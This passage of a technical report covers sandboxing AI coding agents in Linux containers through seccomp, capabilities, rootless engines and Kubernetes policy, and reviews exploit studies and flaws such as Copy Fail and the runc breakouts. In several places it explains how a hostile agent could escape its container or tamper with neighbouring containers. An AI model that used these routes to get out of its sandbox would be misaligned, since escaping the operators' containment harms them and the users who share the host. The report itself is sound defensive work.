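*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds that the right rules can change during a task. Installing packages with npm needs network access, but the tests run afterwards should not have it. The tool lets the software that runs the agent tighten the rules between such steps. It assumes that the kernel has no flaws, so it isn't meant to solve the problem that minimal profiles address. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) similarly argues that fixed policies for open-ended coding tasks are often too loose, too tight or both.

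An operator could record a few hundred agent sessions and allow every system call that appeared. The resulting profile would probably handle common tasks well. But each added program makes its own system calls, so the profile would grow towards the default profile and still fail on an unusual task.

Splitting the work between containers is more practical. The operator can install the expected tools while building the image, when root and a writable filesystem are necessary, and then run the agent with much less privilege. This still separates the phases, but nobody has to predict individual system calls.

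### Why filters are hard to write by hand

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers with seccomp experience try to write a filter. Each had an hour to confine a 115-line C program that checked whether a port was open on a remote server and logged the result. The developers then filled in a usability questionnaire and described their ideal sandbox.

Six of the seven developers produced a working filter. No two filters were the same, and they allowed between 9 and 27 system calls. Two developers copied every call listed by the tracing tool strace, so their filters included 15 calls that the program didn't need, one of which would have let an attacker start other programs. Two developers forgot the call for exiting, which the program makes when something goes wrong. Only one developer restricted the arguments of any call.

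The developers struggled most to work out which line of code caused which system call. For example, `lseek` does not appear in the source code, but the program calls it when it opens its log to add a line. One filter stopped the program because of `restart_syscall`, which the kernel uses internally, and the developer could not reproduce the error. The output of `strace` also mixes the program's own calls with those that load it into memory.

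One developer asked ChatGPT to write the filter from strace's output. The first version allowed every system call by default. The corrected version broke the program when the program tried to rename its full log file, which had not happened during the trace. The developer succeeded in the end, but took longer than the five others who did. A current model would probably write better rules, but would have the same problem if it had only an incomplete trace.

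Seven participants are too few to show how often developers make these mistakes, and they added filters to a program's source code rather than editing a container's profile. But the program was short and never changed, so a filter for an agent's workload would almost certainly be harder to get right.

### Kubernetes's Restricted policy

Operators can start from an existing strict configuration. Kubernetes publishes three levels of security policy for pods, called Privileged, Baseline and Restricted, of which Restricted is the strictest. An administrator can apply it by putting a label on a namespace, a named section of the cluster. Kubernetes then rejects any pod there that breaks the rules.

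Restricted includes all of Baseline's rules. Baseline forbids privileged containers, sharing the host's network or process list, and mounting directories from the host. For Linux containers, Restricted adds these requirements:

- The container must run as a non-root user.
- It must drop all capabilities and may add back only CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE.
- It must set allowPrivilegeEscalation to false, which turns on no-new-privileges.
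- It must use the runtime's default seccomp profile or a custom one saved on the machine.
- It may use only certain kinds of storage volume.

The Restricted policy does not require a minimal seccomp profile, a read-only root filesystem or a user namespace. Its rules don't depend on which program is in the container, so they work equally well when nobody knows what the agent will run. This makes the policy a better starting point for agents than any of the profile generators.

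### A strict configuration for a coding agent

Suppose an agent edits a project with Python, git and a C compiler. The operator has already installed these tools in an image called agent-image, which has an ordinary user with ID 1000. The developer on the host also has ID 1000 and starts the container from the project directory. With rootful Docker, the command is:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  --user 1000:1000 --env HOME=/tmp \
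  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,mode=1777,size=2g \
  --volume "$PWD":/work --workdir /work \
  agent-image
```

Docker applies its default seccomp profile automatically. The Podman command below names a saved copy of Docker's profile, because Podman's own profile lets the agent create user namespaces:

```
podman run --rm -it \
  --userns=keep-id --env HOME=/tmp \
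  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=docker-default.json \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,mode=1777,size=2g \
  --volume "$PWD":/work --workdir /work \
  agent-image
```

On a host with SELinux, Podman users normally also have to add `:Z` after `/work` in the volume option so that the container can read the project. The Docker command does not suit rootless Docker, because container user 1000 usually can't write to the project there.

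The agent can write in only two main places, the project directory and /tmp. It can edit and compile code, run tests, commit changes and install Python packages in a virtual environment inside the project. It can still delete the project or send it elsewhere, so the developer should keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

Dropping all capabilities helps even when the agent runs as non-root under no-new-privileges, because if someone opens a root shell in the running container with `docker exec`, that shell will also have no capabilities.

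To check the result, the operator can read /proc/self/status inside the container. CapBnd should be all zeros, NoNewPrivs should be 1 and Seccomp should be 2.

These settings meet Restricted's rules on users, capabilities, privilege escalation and seccomp, and add a read-only filesystem, which Restricted does not require. In a cluster, however, the operator would have to copy the project into a permitted volume type, because the policy does not allow mounting a directory from the host.

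### What fails and how to restore it

| What fails | Cause | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages with apt or dnf | No root, no capabilities, read-only filesystem | Add the package to the image and start a new container |
| Installing Python packages for the whole system | Read-only filesystem | Use a virtual environment in the project |
| sudo and su | no-new-privileges | Do the privileged step while building the image |
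| gdb's attempt to turn off address randomisation | Seccomp | Tell gdb to leave randomisation on |
| The profiler perf | Seccomp | Add CAP_PERFMON, if the host lets ordinary users profile |
| Chrome's sandbox | Seccomp and no-new-privileges | Allow namespace creation and `chroot` in a separate browser container |
| Programs that require io_uring | Seccomp | Allow the three io_uring calls in a custom profile |

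Package installation will probably cause the most trouble. The safest fix is to rebuild the image, which leaves the project intact because it is stored on the host. If the agent must install system packages during a task, the operator can run the agent as root with a writable filesystem and add back five capabilities: CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, SETGID and SETUID. A few packages also need FSETID or SETFCAP. Even all seven are fewer than Docker's default 14, but root in a rootful container can then change any file in the mounted project.

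Debuggers mostly work on recent kernels, but gdb may warn that it could not turn off address randomisation, which places a program at a different memory address each time it runs. Docker's profile blocks the `personality` value that gdb uses to turn it off. The gdb command `set disable-randomization off` stops the warning without weakening the container.

Attaching a debugger to a running program can also fail because, as Ghavamnia and colleagues explain, Linux by default limits tracing to processes with a predefined relationship, such as parent and child. The agent can usually avoid this by starting the program from the debugger.

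Adding CAP_PERFMON to the Docker container above makes the seccomp filter allow the profiling call, though the non-root agent still doesn't gain the capability. Allowing the call can be enough for perf, because many kernels let ordinary users profile their own programs.

Chrome is the hardest program to run under a minimal profile. It isolates web pages by creating namespaces, but Docker's profile blocks their creation. Its older method relies on a set-user-ID program, which no-new-privileges blocks. Developers often get around this by starting Chrome with `--no-sandbox`, but a malicious page that exploits the browser can then reach everything the agent can.

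A better solution is to run the browser in its own container, without the project directory, and let the agent control it over a private network. The browser's seccomp profile can be a copy of Docker's that also allows `chroot` and lets `clone` and `unshare` create namespaces. Docker's profile blocks `chroot` when the container lacks CAP_SYS_CHROOT. The agent's shell keeps the stricter filter. Chrome may also need more than Docker's default 64 megabytes of shared memory, which the operator can raise with `--shm-size`.

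### Trimming the default profile

To tighten the agent's filter, an operator can copy the default profile, delete a few calls from its allowlist and load the edited copy with `--security-opt seccomp=agent.json`. Good candidates for removal are `mq_notify`, which reports new messages in a queue, and `io_submit`, the older interface for asynchronous file access. Confine blocked `mq_notify` in 146 of its 150 images and `io_submit` in 142, and kernel flaws have been found in both calls. Python, git and compilers don't normally need either call, although some databases use `io_submit`.

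If the agent never debugs programs, the operator can also remove `ptrace` and the two calls that read and write another process's memory. This takes little effort and is unlikely to break ordinary coding tasks, but it leaves most of the several hundred calls the default profile allows. Running the agent as a non-root user, dropping all capabilities and keeping the default filter on matter more.

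## Studies that replay known exploits against container settings

Most studies of minimal profiles counted a kernel flaw as blocked if the profile removed the system calls that lead to it. In a replay study, researchers test settings more directly by running a published exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, against a container to see whether it still works. The main replay study of Docker's default settings dates from 2018. Two later projects, SecQuant and SySched, score exposure without running attacks.

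### Which exploits worked against default Docker

For *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues collected the latest 100 Linux exploits from each of the four categories in Exploit-db, a public archive, in October 2017. They discarded those likely to fail in containers, such as attacks on browsers, which left 223 of the 400.

The researchers sorted the exploits by target (web application, server, library or kernel) and by result (leaked information, remote control, denial of service or privilege escalation). They counted 132 exploits against web applications and 46 against the kernel. Of the kernel exploits, 35 could escalate privileges.

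The researchers then dropped 41 exploits that failed on ordinary Linux. They kept every privilege escalation exploit, but only one example of each group of other exploits that worked in a similar way. They ran the remaining 88 by hand on ordinary Linux and again with Docker 17.09.1 in its default configuration.

| Target | Worked on ordinary Linux | Worked with default Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 29 | 25 |
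| Servers | 14 | 11 |
| Libraries | 8 | 8 |
| Kernel | 37 | 6 |
| Total | 88 | 50 |

Of the 50 successful exploits, 44 attacked a vulnerable program inside the container from outside. Docker's settings are not meant to fix such a program, and a hostile agent doesn't need to break into one because its commands already run in the container. The total is therefore easy to misread, as when *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a survey of cloud security, reports that 57% of the vulnerabilities "can breach containers with default settings".

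The kernel exploits are the relevant ones for agents. Docker's defaults stopped 31 of the 37. Of the six that worked, four escalated privileges and two caused a denial of service.

Docker does not limit a container's processor time or memory by default. When Lin and colleagues set such limits, five more denial-of-service attacks on servers and libraries failed.

### What stopped the privilege escalations

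The sample included 37 privilege escalations, 30 through the kernel and seven through web applications or servers. Docker's defaults stopped 33 of them. Capabilities, seccomp and LSMs together blocked 32, and namespaces and control groups blocked eight, so both groups of mechanisms blocked most of those eight.

The paper's summary gives a lower figure for capabilities, seccomp and LSMs, 25 of 37. That figure applies when the operator has added CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets a process configure the network. Seven more exploits work with that capability, so the paper often reports 11 successful exploits rather than four. An agent might not need the operator to add it, because under Podman's 2024 seccomp profile a process can gain CAP_NET_ADMIN inside a new user namespace. That might be enough for some of the seven exploits, but the study did not test Podman.

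Lin and colleagues attribute the failed escalations mainly to capabilities. Some exploits needed a capability that Docker withholds. Others made the attacker root, but only with the 14 capabilities in the container's bounding set. The researchers counted these as blocked because root on the host had all 38 capabilities that existed then.

An exploit of the latter kind gains little if the agent already runs as root. If the agent runs as an ordinary user, the exploit could give it Docker's default capabilities, unless the operator has dropped them all.

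Seccomp stopped exploits that needed `mount`, `keyctl`, `ptrace` or `bpf`. LSMs mainly stopped exploits that had to mount a filesystem, which seccomp also stopped. One of these worked only after the researchers allowed mounting in both the AppArmor and seccomp policies, so either policy alone was enough to stop it. Namespaces stopped exploits that altered the system's password file, because they could reach only the container's copy.

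Four exploits got past every layer. Two used flaws in packet sockets, so dropping CAP_NET_RAW would probably have stopped both, unless the process could regain it in a new user namespace. The other two used a flaw in the `waitid` system call, which a general-purpose seccomp profile could hardly block because programs use it to wait for their child processes.

The researchers stopped all 11 exploits by adding fewer than ten lines of code to the kernel. The new code prevents a process in a container from raising its own privileges through the kernel's usual function. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might bypass the check by changing the privilege data directly.

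### How SecQuant scores exposure

Replaying exploits by hand is slow, and many exploits no longer run. *SecQuant* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2022) instead scores container runtimes, the programs that start and run containers. The score combines how useful each system call is to attackers with whether a call made in the container reaches the host's kernel.

To measure usefulness, they collected 298 exploit programs for the Linux kernel and worked out which system calls each one used. A simple count would be misleading, because exploits use calls such as `close` for routine work. They therefore adapted a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. For each exploit that uses a given call, they calculate:

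rarity = log_N(N / (n + 1))

relevance = (severity / 10) × k / (c + 1)

value = rarity × relevance

N is the number of exploits in the collection, and n is the number that use the call. Of the collection's c exploits for the same flaw, k use the call. Severity is the flaw's rating on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The call's risk weight is its average value across all the exploits that use it.

For example, `add_key`, which adds a key to the kernel's keyring, appears in three exploits, all for one flaw with a severity of 7.2. Its rarity is about 0.76 and its relevance is 0.72 × 3/4 = 0.54. Multiplying the two gives a weight of about 0.41, the second highest of 185 calls. `close` has the lowest weight, 0.03.

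The researchers then made these calls from inside containers and traced what reached the host's kernel. With runc, the runtime Docker normally uses, 176 of 188 tested calls passed through. gVisor handles most calls in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, and 37 of 190 passed through in one configuration. Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine, and 43 of 191 passed through in one configuration.

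A runtime's score adds up the full weights of the calls that pass through, plus those of the calls the runtime itself makes in response, usually counted at a tenth. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this discount is subjective. gVisor and Kata make many calls in response, so a smaller discount would reduce their advantage.

gVisor and Kata had 4.2 to 7.5 times less exposure on this score than runc and three other ordinary runtimes. Baviskar and colleagues summarise this as secure runtimes being that many times "more secure than their default counterparts", which could suggest that someone had tightened Docker's default settings. In fact, the comparison is between different kinds of runtime. It does not compare default with hardened Docker, or rootful with rootless containers, and the paper doesn't state which seccomp profile the ordinary runtimes used. Nor does the ratio mean that attacks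 succeed 4.2 to 7.5 times less often, because it compares scores and not the results of attacks.

The weights are also a poor guide to editing a seccomp profile. `capset`, which changes a process's capabilities, has the highest weight because of one exploit for a maximum-severity flaw from 2000. `rename`, which ordinary programs use, ranks 9th, while `unshare`, which creates namespaces, ranks 99th and `bpf` ranks 109th. An operator who blocked calls in this order would break a coding agent long before blocking user namespaces. The researchers suggest that comparing exploits with harmless programs could improve the weights.

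### Keeping containers away from risky neighbours

A container with a strict seccomp profile is still at risk from a neighbour with a looser one, because an attacker who takes over the shared kernel through the neighbour controls both. *Securing Container-based Clouds with Syscall-aware Scheduling* (Le, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) presents SySched, a tool that decides which machine in a Kubernetes cluster should run each container and tries to group containers that use similar system calls.

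In its simplest form, SySched's score for a container is the number of system calls that its neighbours are allowed to make but it is not. A machine's score is the sum of its containers' scores. An administrator can give particular calls extra weight.

Suppose container A uses system calls 1, 2, 3 and 5, and container B uses 4, 7 and 8. Putting them on one machine would expose A to three extra calls and B to four, for a score of 7, so SySched puts them on separate machines. A third container, C, uses calls 1, 3, 5 and 9. Putting C with A would expose each to one extra call, for a score of 2, while putting it with B would score 7, so SySched puts C with A.

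The researchers tested SySched with three copies each of 42 popular containers on clusters of 5 to 42 machines. With profiles recorded from test workloads, it cut the total score by about half compared with Kubernetes's default scheduler. Profiles from Confine, the static analysis tool, allowed about 2.5 times as many system calls as the recorded profiles and differed less from each other, but the score still fell by up to 51%.

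The SySched study also covered 40 known kernel flaws whose system calls appeared in at least one container's profile. In the best case, SySched reduced the number of machines exposed to a flaw by the equivalent of 46% of the cluster. The number of containers at risk fell by up to 48%. Most improvements were much smaller, between one and five machines, and 13 flaws showed no improvement because nearly every container used the relevant calls. The researchers did not run exploits. They assumed that any container allowed to make a vulnerable call could take over its machine.

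Running similar containers on the same machine can slow them down. The throughput of RabbitMQ, a message broker, fell by 46% when its copies shared a machine, but MySQL and nginx performed better beside copies of themselves than in a mixed group.

SySched would probably help other services more than the agents. Agent containers that all use Docker's default profile don't raise one another's scores, so the tool would tend to place them together, away from tightly confined services. An operator can get much of the same benefit by running agents on separate machines. Neither arrangement protects agents on the same machine from one another.

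### Rootless and hardened containers

A brief search found no study from 2023 to 2026 that replays exploits to compare rootful with rootless containers, or Docker's defaults with hardened settings. Two recent studies come fairly close. Haq, Nguyen and colleagues used 51 real vulnerabilities in *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms* (2024), but they tested software that detects unusual behaviour rather than container settings. Kang and colleagues compared automatically generated profiles, so their results don't show how much a general hardened configuration would help.

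The closest evidence on user namespaces comes from an older paper, *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (2021). Reeves, Tian and colleagues examined 59 vulnerabilities in 11 container runtimes and found public exploits for 28, and 13 of those vulnerabilities allowed an escape. Nine exploits covered the 13, and all nine relied on a host resource, such as a file, becoming accessible inside the container. Mapping the container's root to an ordinary host user stopped seven of the nine.

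This supports using rootless containers or Docker's userns-remap option. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), also recommends user namespaces as a mitigation for newer flaws in runc. But Reeves and colleagues studied only runtime flaws and assumed that the administrator had dealt with kernel bugs, so their result of seven out of nine can't be applied to kernel exploits.

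### What replays and scores can show

An exploit that succeeds in a replay proves that the tested settings were not enough on that kernel. A failed exploit is weaker evidence that the settings protect the container. Lin and colleagues found no existing collection of container exploits, so they used exploits for Linux in general. Such an exploit may fail in a container only because its author never tried to escape from one. Every exploit they tried for Dirty COW, a 2016 kernel flaw, failed in default Docker, yet Jang and colleagues list Dirty COW among the infamous vulnerabilities affecting containers. An attacker who knows the container's settings can look for another way to use the same flaw.

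Nearly all the flaws in the 2018 study date from 2016 or 2017, and the researchers had to install old Linux distributions to run some of the exploits. Docker's defaults have since changed and now allow `ptrace` on recent kernels. The study is therefore better evidence of how the layers work together than of how many current exploits Docker would stop.

The study's percentages also depend on which exploits people had published. Four of the seven exploits that needed CAP_NET_ADMIN target the same flaw. If Exploit-db had contained only one exploit for that flaw, Docker would have blocked a different share of exploits with the same settings.

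Real containers don't always have the default protections either. Baviskar and colleagues describe a study of five commercial container services in which some containers had seccomp switched off.

Counting allowed system calls doesn't require working exploits, but it gives less information about attacks. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of tools for running AI-written code, reports that Docker 29.5.2's default profile allows 361 calls unconditionally, and 426 if calls that depend on a capability, kernel version or processor type are included. Neither count predicts how many exploits would fail, because an exploit needs only the calls that lead to the flaw it targets. The `waitid` exploits, for example, could work under a profile that blocked hundreds of unrelated calls.

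Many exploits can run even under much tighter profiles. Baviskar and colleagues report on a project that looked for characteristic sequences of system calls in 106 exploit programs. Confine's profiles failed to block exploits that used only permitted calls. Matching these sequences could have stopped 60% to 86% of the exploits that Confine missed.

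## Real flaws and which defaults would have stopped them

A newly disclosed flaw is a harder test of container settings than a replay study of old exploits, because operators face it with whatever defaults they already have. The most useful recent case for agent containers is Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026. Exploiting it required no added capability, and Docker's default seccomp profile allowed the one type of socket it depended on.

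### What Copy Fail could change

Linux keeps recently used file contents in an area of memory called the page cache. Processes that read the same file normally get the same cached copy. Copy Fail is a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code that lets an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they can read, while the file on disk stays the same. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), a follow-up from the flaw's discoverers, describes it as a controlled four-byte write that an attacker can repeat.

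To exploit Copy Fail, an attacker only needs to run code on an affected kernel and open an AF_ALG socket, which programs use to access the kernel's cryptography. Docker says the exploit is trivial and works on every unpatched kernel released since 2017. Im says kernel attacks between containers usually corrupt kernel memory, which makes them fragile and often ties them to particular kernel versions. Copy Fail runs no code in the kernel and gives the same result every time.

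Most of the settings in a strict agent configuration would not have stopped Copy Fail from altering the cached copy of a file. Dropping all capabilities and running as an ordinary user make no difference, because the attack needs neither capabilities nor root. A read-only filesystem blocks normal writes, but Copy Fail only needs to read the file. The no-new-privileges flag should stop the best-known use of the flaw, in which the attacker becomes root through an altered set-user-ID program, but the altered copy would still be in the cache for other processes to read.

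Read-only mounts from the host are therefore less safe than they look. If an operator mounts the host's compilers read-only in an agent's container, a hostile agent on a vulnerable kernel could change the cached copies that the host runs. Im warns that mounting host directories in containers gives an attacker more targets, including the host's own programs.

### How quickly fixes arrived

The dates below come from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) and from Docker's blog and release notes.

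| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The discoverers privately contact the kernel's developers |
| 1 April | The developers add a fix to the main version of Linux |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a public CVE entry, and Red Hat rates it Moderate |
| 29 April | The discoverers publish a technical account and a working exploit |
| 1 May | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited, and Docker releases version 29.4.2 |
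| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first fix, for RHEL 9 |
| 6 May | Docker releases version 29.4.3 |
| 27 May | Docker reports that Ubuntu still has no kernel fix |

Red Hat's bulletin lists boot arguments that disable the affected function, and Docker's own post explains how to stop the faulty code from loading on kernels that build it as a separate module. Docker therefore slightly overstated the case when it wrote that for several days its engine was the only place where users could act without waiting for a new kernel. But boot arguments take effect only when the machine restarts, while an engine upgrade requires only a restart of Docker.

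Red Hat also recommends measures that limit local access, such as disabling SSH. These measures do little to protect a machine that runs agents, because each agent already has a local shell.

### Docker's first fix and what it broke

Docker 29.4.2 changed the default seccomp profile to block `socket` calls that request AF_ALG. Seccomp filters can't distinguish address families in the older `socketcall`, so Docker blocked that call entirely.

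This affected more software than Docker's developers expected. They thought only old software would be affected, because Linux 4.3 had given 32-bit programs direct socket calls. On 32-bit x86, however, older versions of the C library and all Go programs still sent every socket operation through `socketcall`. SteamCMD, a tool for installing game servers, and some Windows programs running under Wine also lost network connections.

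Docker published a substitute profile that allowed `socketcall` again and told users to apply it only to containers that needed it. In the release notes, Docker warned that those containers could still exploit Copy Fail. It also warned users not to solve the problem by turning seccomp off, which is the reaction Daniel Walsh feared when he defended Podman's looser profile.

The `socketcall` route also works from a 64-bit container, because any process on an ordinary 64-bit x86 machine can switch to the 32-bit calling convention, as Docker explains in its post. Im rates a seccomp rule against AF_ALG as fully effective in a list of controls, but mentions only `socket`. Docker's experience suggests that such a rule stops the published exploit, but that an attacker could get around it by adapting the exploit to use `socketcall`.

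### Moving the block to AppArmor and SELinux

Five days later, version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that cover both `socket` and `socketcall`. Docker kept the seccomp rule for `socket` as an extra layer.

On hosts with SELinux, such as Fedora and RHEL, the new protection works only if the Docker daemon runs with `selinux-enabled`, which is off by default. Many operators probably assume that SELinux covers their containers because it is active on the host.

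| Host running Docker 29.4.3 as root | AF_ALG through `socket` | AF_ALG through `socketcall` |
|---|---|---|
| AppArmor active | Blocked | Blocked |
| SELinux active, Docker's option on and its rule loaded | Blocked | Blocked |
| SELinux active, Docker's option off | Blocked | Open |
| No LSM | Blocked | Open |

Docker's post is inconsistent about this gap. It first says that users running version 29.4.3 or later are not exposed, even on an unpatched kernel, but near the end it says that `socketcall` remains open on systems without an LSM. The second statement is the one to rely on. Rootless Docker has the same gap on AppArmor hosts because it does not support AppArmor.

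Version 29.4.3 also made restarting the daemon update the default AppArmor profile. Before that, the host had to reboot first, so an operator could upgrade Docker and unknowingly keep the old rules. In September 2026, version 29.8.0 added similar LSM rules for AF_VSOCK sockets, which containers could still open through `socketcall`.

The socket rule that Docker withdrew in 2017 would have stopped the public Copy Fail exploit in default containers from the first day. The exploit uses the ordinary `socket` call to open an AF_ALG socket, and the rule's list of permitted families left out AF_ALG. An attacker could have modified the exploit to get around the rule, but with hindsight this partial block was worth keeping because it would have given operators more time to patch.

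None of these changes protects a container that does not use Docker's profiles, such as one with Podman's defaults.

### Copy Fail in a rootless container

An engineer who works on GNOME's build machines tested the public exploit with rootless Podman on a Fedora 43 virtual machine with a vulnerable kernel, and published the result on dragonsreach.it. The exploit started as an ordinary user inside the container and became root there. The container's ID map linked that root user to host user 1000, an account created to run Podman.

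The engineer had turned seccomp off and added CAP_SYS_PTRACE to trace the exploit, so the result is evidence about the ID map but not about Podman's seccomp filter. The filter would probably have made no difference, since Podman's profile permits the socket.

One reading of the test is that rootless Podman worked as intended, because the exploit gave the attacker no extra privileges outside the container. The exploit succeeded completely, but the attacker could not use the new root identity to read the host's password file or change its system files.

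The engineer added the next day that an ID map limits which users a process can act as, but Copy Fail changes cached files without needing permission to write to them. Containers built on the same image layers read the same cached copies, so a hostile build job that never becomes root on the host could still alter a program that another job then runs.

Im demonstrated this kind of attack in a Kubernetes cluster two weeks later. A compromised container running a standard Python image altered a file that a separate, hardened payments service also used. The payments image had a different name but was built on the Python image. Scanners that check files on disk or in an image registry would have found nothing, because only the copy in memory had changed.

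The engineer still thinks rootless containers make an attack considerably harder, because the attacker has to know which images share layers, whether those layers contain set-user-ID programs, and whether other jobs run them. Im's demonstration weakens this argument, because it altered an ordinary Python file that the other container loaded. The attacker also needs to know little about the layers when a team runs dozens of agents from one image.

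In a second demonstration, Im started from an unprivileged container and obtained a root shell on the host, an Amazon cloud machine. The attack worked only if the host's root user later ran a program whose cached copy had changed. Neither Im nor the GNOME engineer tried this attack against a rootless engine, which runs as an ordinary user. The Podman test therefore doesn't rule out gaining root on the host, particularly where root runs some of the same files.

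For one developer running one agent, the first reading matters more, and rootless Podman is clearly better than a rootful engine. The second reading matters more on a shared build server. Rootless Podman normally stores each user's images in that user's home directory, so running agents from separate host accounts should stop the agents from sharing cached layers. Updating the kernel removes the flaw itself. For workloads that must stay apart, Im recommends virtual machines or gVisor, which do not share the host's page cache with the container.

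### A flaw that Docker's filter did block

CVE-2022-0185, from January 2022, was a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become root on the host. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-0185 in Linux Kernel Can Allow Container Escape in Kubernetes*, the attacker needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but only in the current namespace. A process could therefore get the capability by creating a user namespace, but Docker's default seccomp profile blocks the system call that creates one.

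Aqua Security tried that call in two containers. It failed in a default Docker container but succeeded in a Kubernetes container with no seccomp profile. The Kubernetes container had started with the same 14 capabilities that Docker grants, which do not include CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but the new shell had every Linux capability.

Two other tests suggest that the filter was the cause. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* (2023) ran the same command in Docker with and without seccomp, and it worked only without. In CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185*, a Kubernetes pod with the runtime's default profile could not gain CAP_SYS_ADMIN this way. Both tests check the condition that the flaw required, not how reliably an exploit would then have worked, though Aqua Security reports that one of the flaw's discoverers had posted a demonstration of a container breakout.

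Dropping Docker's 14 default capabilities would not have protected the container without a seccomp filter, because creating a user namespace normally requires none of them. Rootless Docker's seccomp filter would have blocked the attempt to create one. On a vulnerable kernel, a rootless Podman container with the looser 2024 profile could have met the condition for the exploit, and the ID map would not necessarily have contained it.

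If operators can't patch a host immediately, Aqua Security suggests turning off unprivileged user namespaces, which is practical only on hosts without rootless engines.

Docker's default filter blocked CVE-2022-0185 before its developers knew about the flaw, because they had already made creating namespaces a privileged operation. They had not restricted AF_ALG in the same way by April 2026. A default filter works well against new flaws in parts of the kernel that its maintainers already distrust, but gives no protection against flaws in little-used interfaces they have left open.

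### The runc flaws of November 2025

A container's seccomp profile does not restrict runc, the runtime that sets the container up. On 5 November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws that could each lead to a full escape. All three let an attacker misdirect runc while it prepared the container, exposing or changing sensitive files under /proc.

The attacker needed to influence how the container's filesystems were mounted. Sarai, an engineer at SUSE, says that operators who never run images from unknown sources were not exposed. But Dockerfiles can also contain custom mounts, so building an untrusted project was enough. An agent that can build images from repositories it has just downloaded therefore has an obvious way to use these flaws, unlike one that only works inside a container from a trusted image.

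The advisory assesses several protections for each flaw:

| Protection | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace that excludes host root | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not listed as a protection |
| Non-root user with no-new-privileges | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not listed as a protection |
| Rootless container | Blocks it through the user namespace | Blocks it through the user namespace | Blocks most of the harmful writes |
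| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks it | Does not help | Does not help |
| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Should block it | Does not stop the full attack |

AppArmor and SELinux offer little practical protection even against the flaws they can stop, because CVE-2025-52881 can prevent runc from applying their restrictions to the container. An attacker could combine it with either of the other flaws.

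User namespaces protect against the first two flaws because the kernel applies ordinary ownership rules to files under /proc. Those files belong to the host's root user, so a container whose user namespace does not map that user cannot write to them. Dropping capabilities while still running as the host's root might not help, since the process would still have the owner's ID. The advisory does not discuss capabilities or seccomp as protections against any of the three flaws.

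CVE-2025-52881 causes runc itself to write to the wrong file. Docker's userns-remap option may not help, because runc still runs as the host's root. A rootless engine runs runc as an ordinary user, which is why the advisory recommends rootless containers.

Podman users were also affected. Sarai reported that crun and youki, two alternatives to runc, had similar flaws, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2025:21702* (2025) updated Podman itself on RHEL 9 because of CVE-2025-52881. The developers of LXC, an older container system, have a policy of considering any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure, so they don't count such escapes as security flaws. Treating these containers as insecure is sensible when an agent builds untrusted projects.

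### Flaws in copying files to a container

The command `docker cp` copies files between the host and a container, and Docker's daemon performs much of the copying. Docker 29.5.1, released on 18 May 2026, fixed three flaws in the copying process.

CVE-2026-41567 was the most serious. When a user sent a compressed archive into a container, the daemon could run a decompression program from the container's files instead of the host's own program. According to GitHub's *GHSA-X86F-5XW2-FM2R* (2026), a malicious program in the image would then run as root on the host with unrestricted capabilities. The container's limits did not apply because the program ran outside it.

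The attack worked only if the user supplied an archive already compressed with xz or gzip, and ordinary uses of `docker cp` send an uncompressed one. The advisory recommends running only trusted images. For agents, this may not be enough, because an agent running as root that follows a planted instruction can alter the programs in a trusted image after the container starts. A read-only root filesystem makes this harder.

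The other two flaws depended on timing. A process in the container could change a path while the daemon was preparing to copy files:

- CVE-2026-41568 let the process create empty files or directories anywhere on the host, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41568*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41568* rates it as low impact because the timing is difficult.
- CVE-2026-42306 could redirect a mount to any host path and possibly overwrite host files, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42306*.

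Both flaws affected only containers with a mounted volume. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41767* adds that an operator had to start copying files, or make an equivalent request to Docker, while a hostile process was running. A web server might rarely meet these conditions, but a coding agent usually has a mounted project directory, and the software around it may copy files in and out all day.

The damage should be smaller under rootless Docker, although this isn't in the advisories. A Podman maintainer closed the entry for CVE-2026-42306 in a Red Hat bug report (2026) because Podman does not depend on Docker's daemon.

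Docker has since fixed two more flaws in copying. It fixed the first, CVE-2026-17106, in July. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* warns that this flaw could let a malicious container overwrite host files and possibly run code as the user who ran the copy command. The alert also names `sbx cp`, the copy command of another Docker tool. A rootless daemon helps less here because the attack targets the user's own account. In November, version 29.10.1 fixed CVE-2026-135124, which let a container make a read-only mount writable during a copy.

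Five flaws in about six months are a good reason to avoid `docker cp` with a running agent container. The operator and the agent can share files through a mounted project directory instead.

### A build that lost its filter

BuildKit is the part of Docker that builds images. It can load a "frontend", a program that translates a build file into individual steps, and a Dockerfile can name a frontend from the internet. Before BuildKit 0.31.1, a malicious frontend could switch off seccomp and AppArmor for a build container (CVE-2026-61711). Docker included BuildKit 0.31.1 in version 29.6.1 on 26 June 2026.

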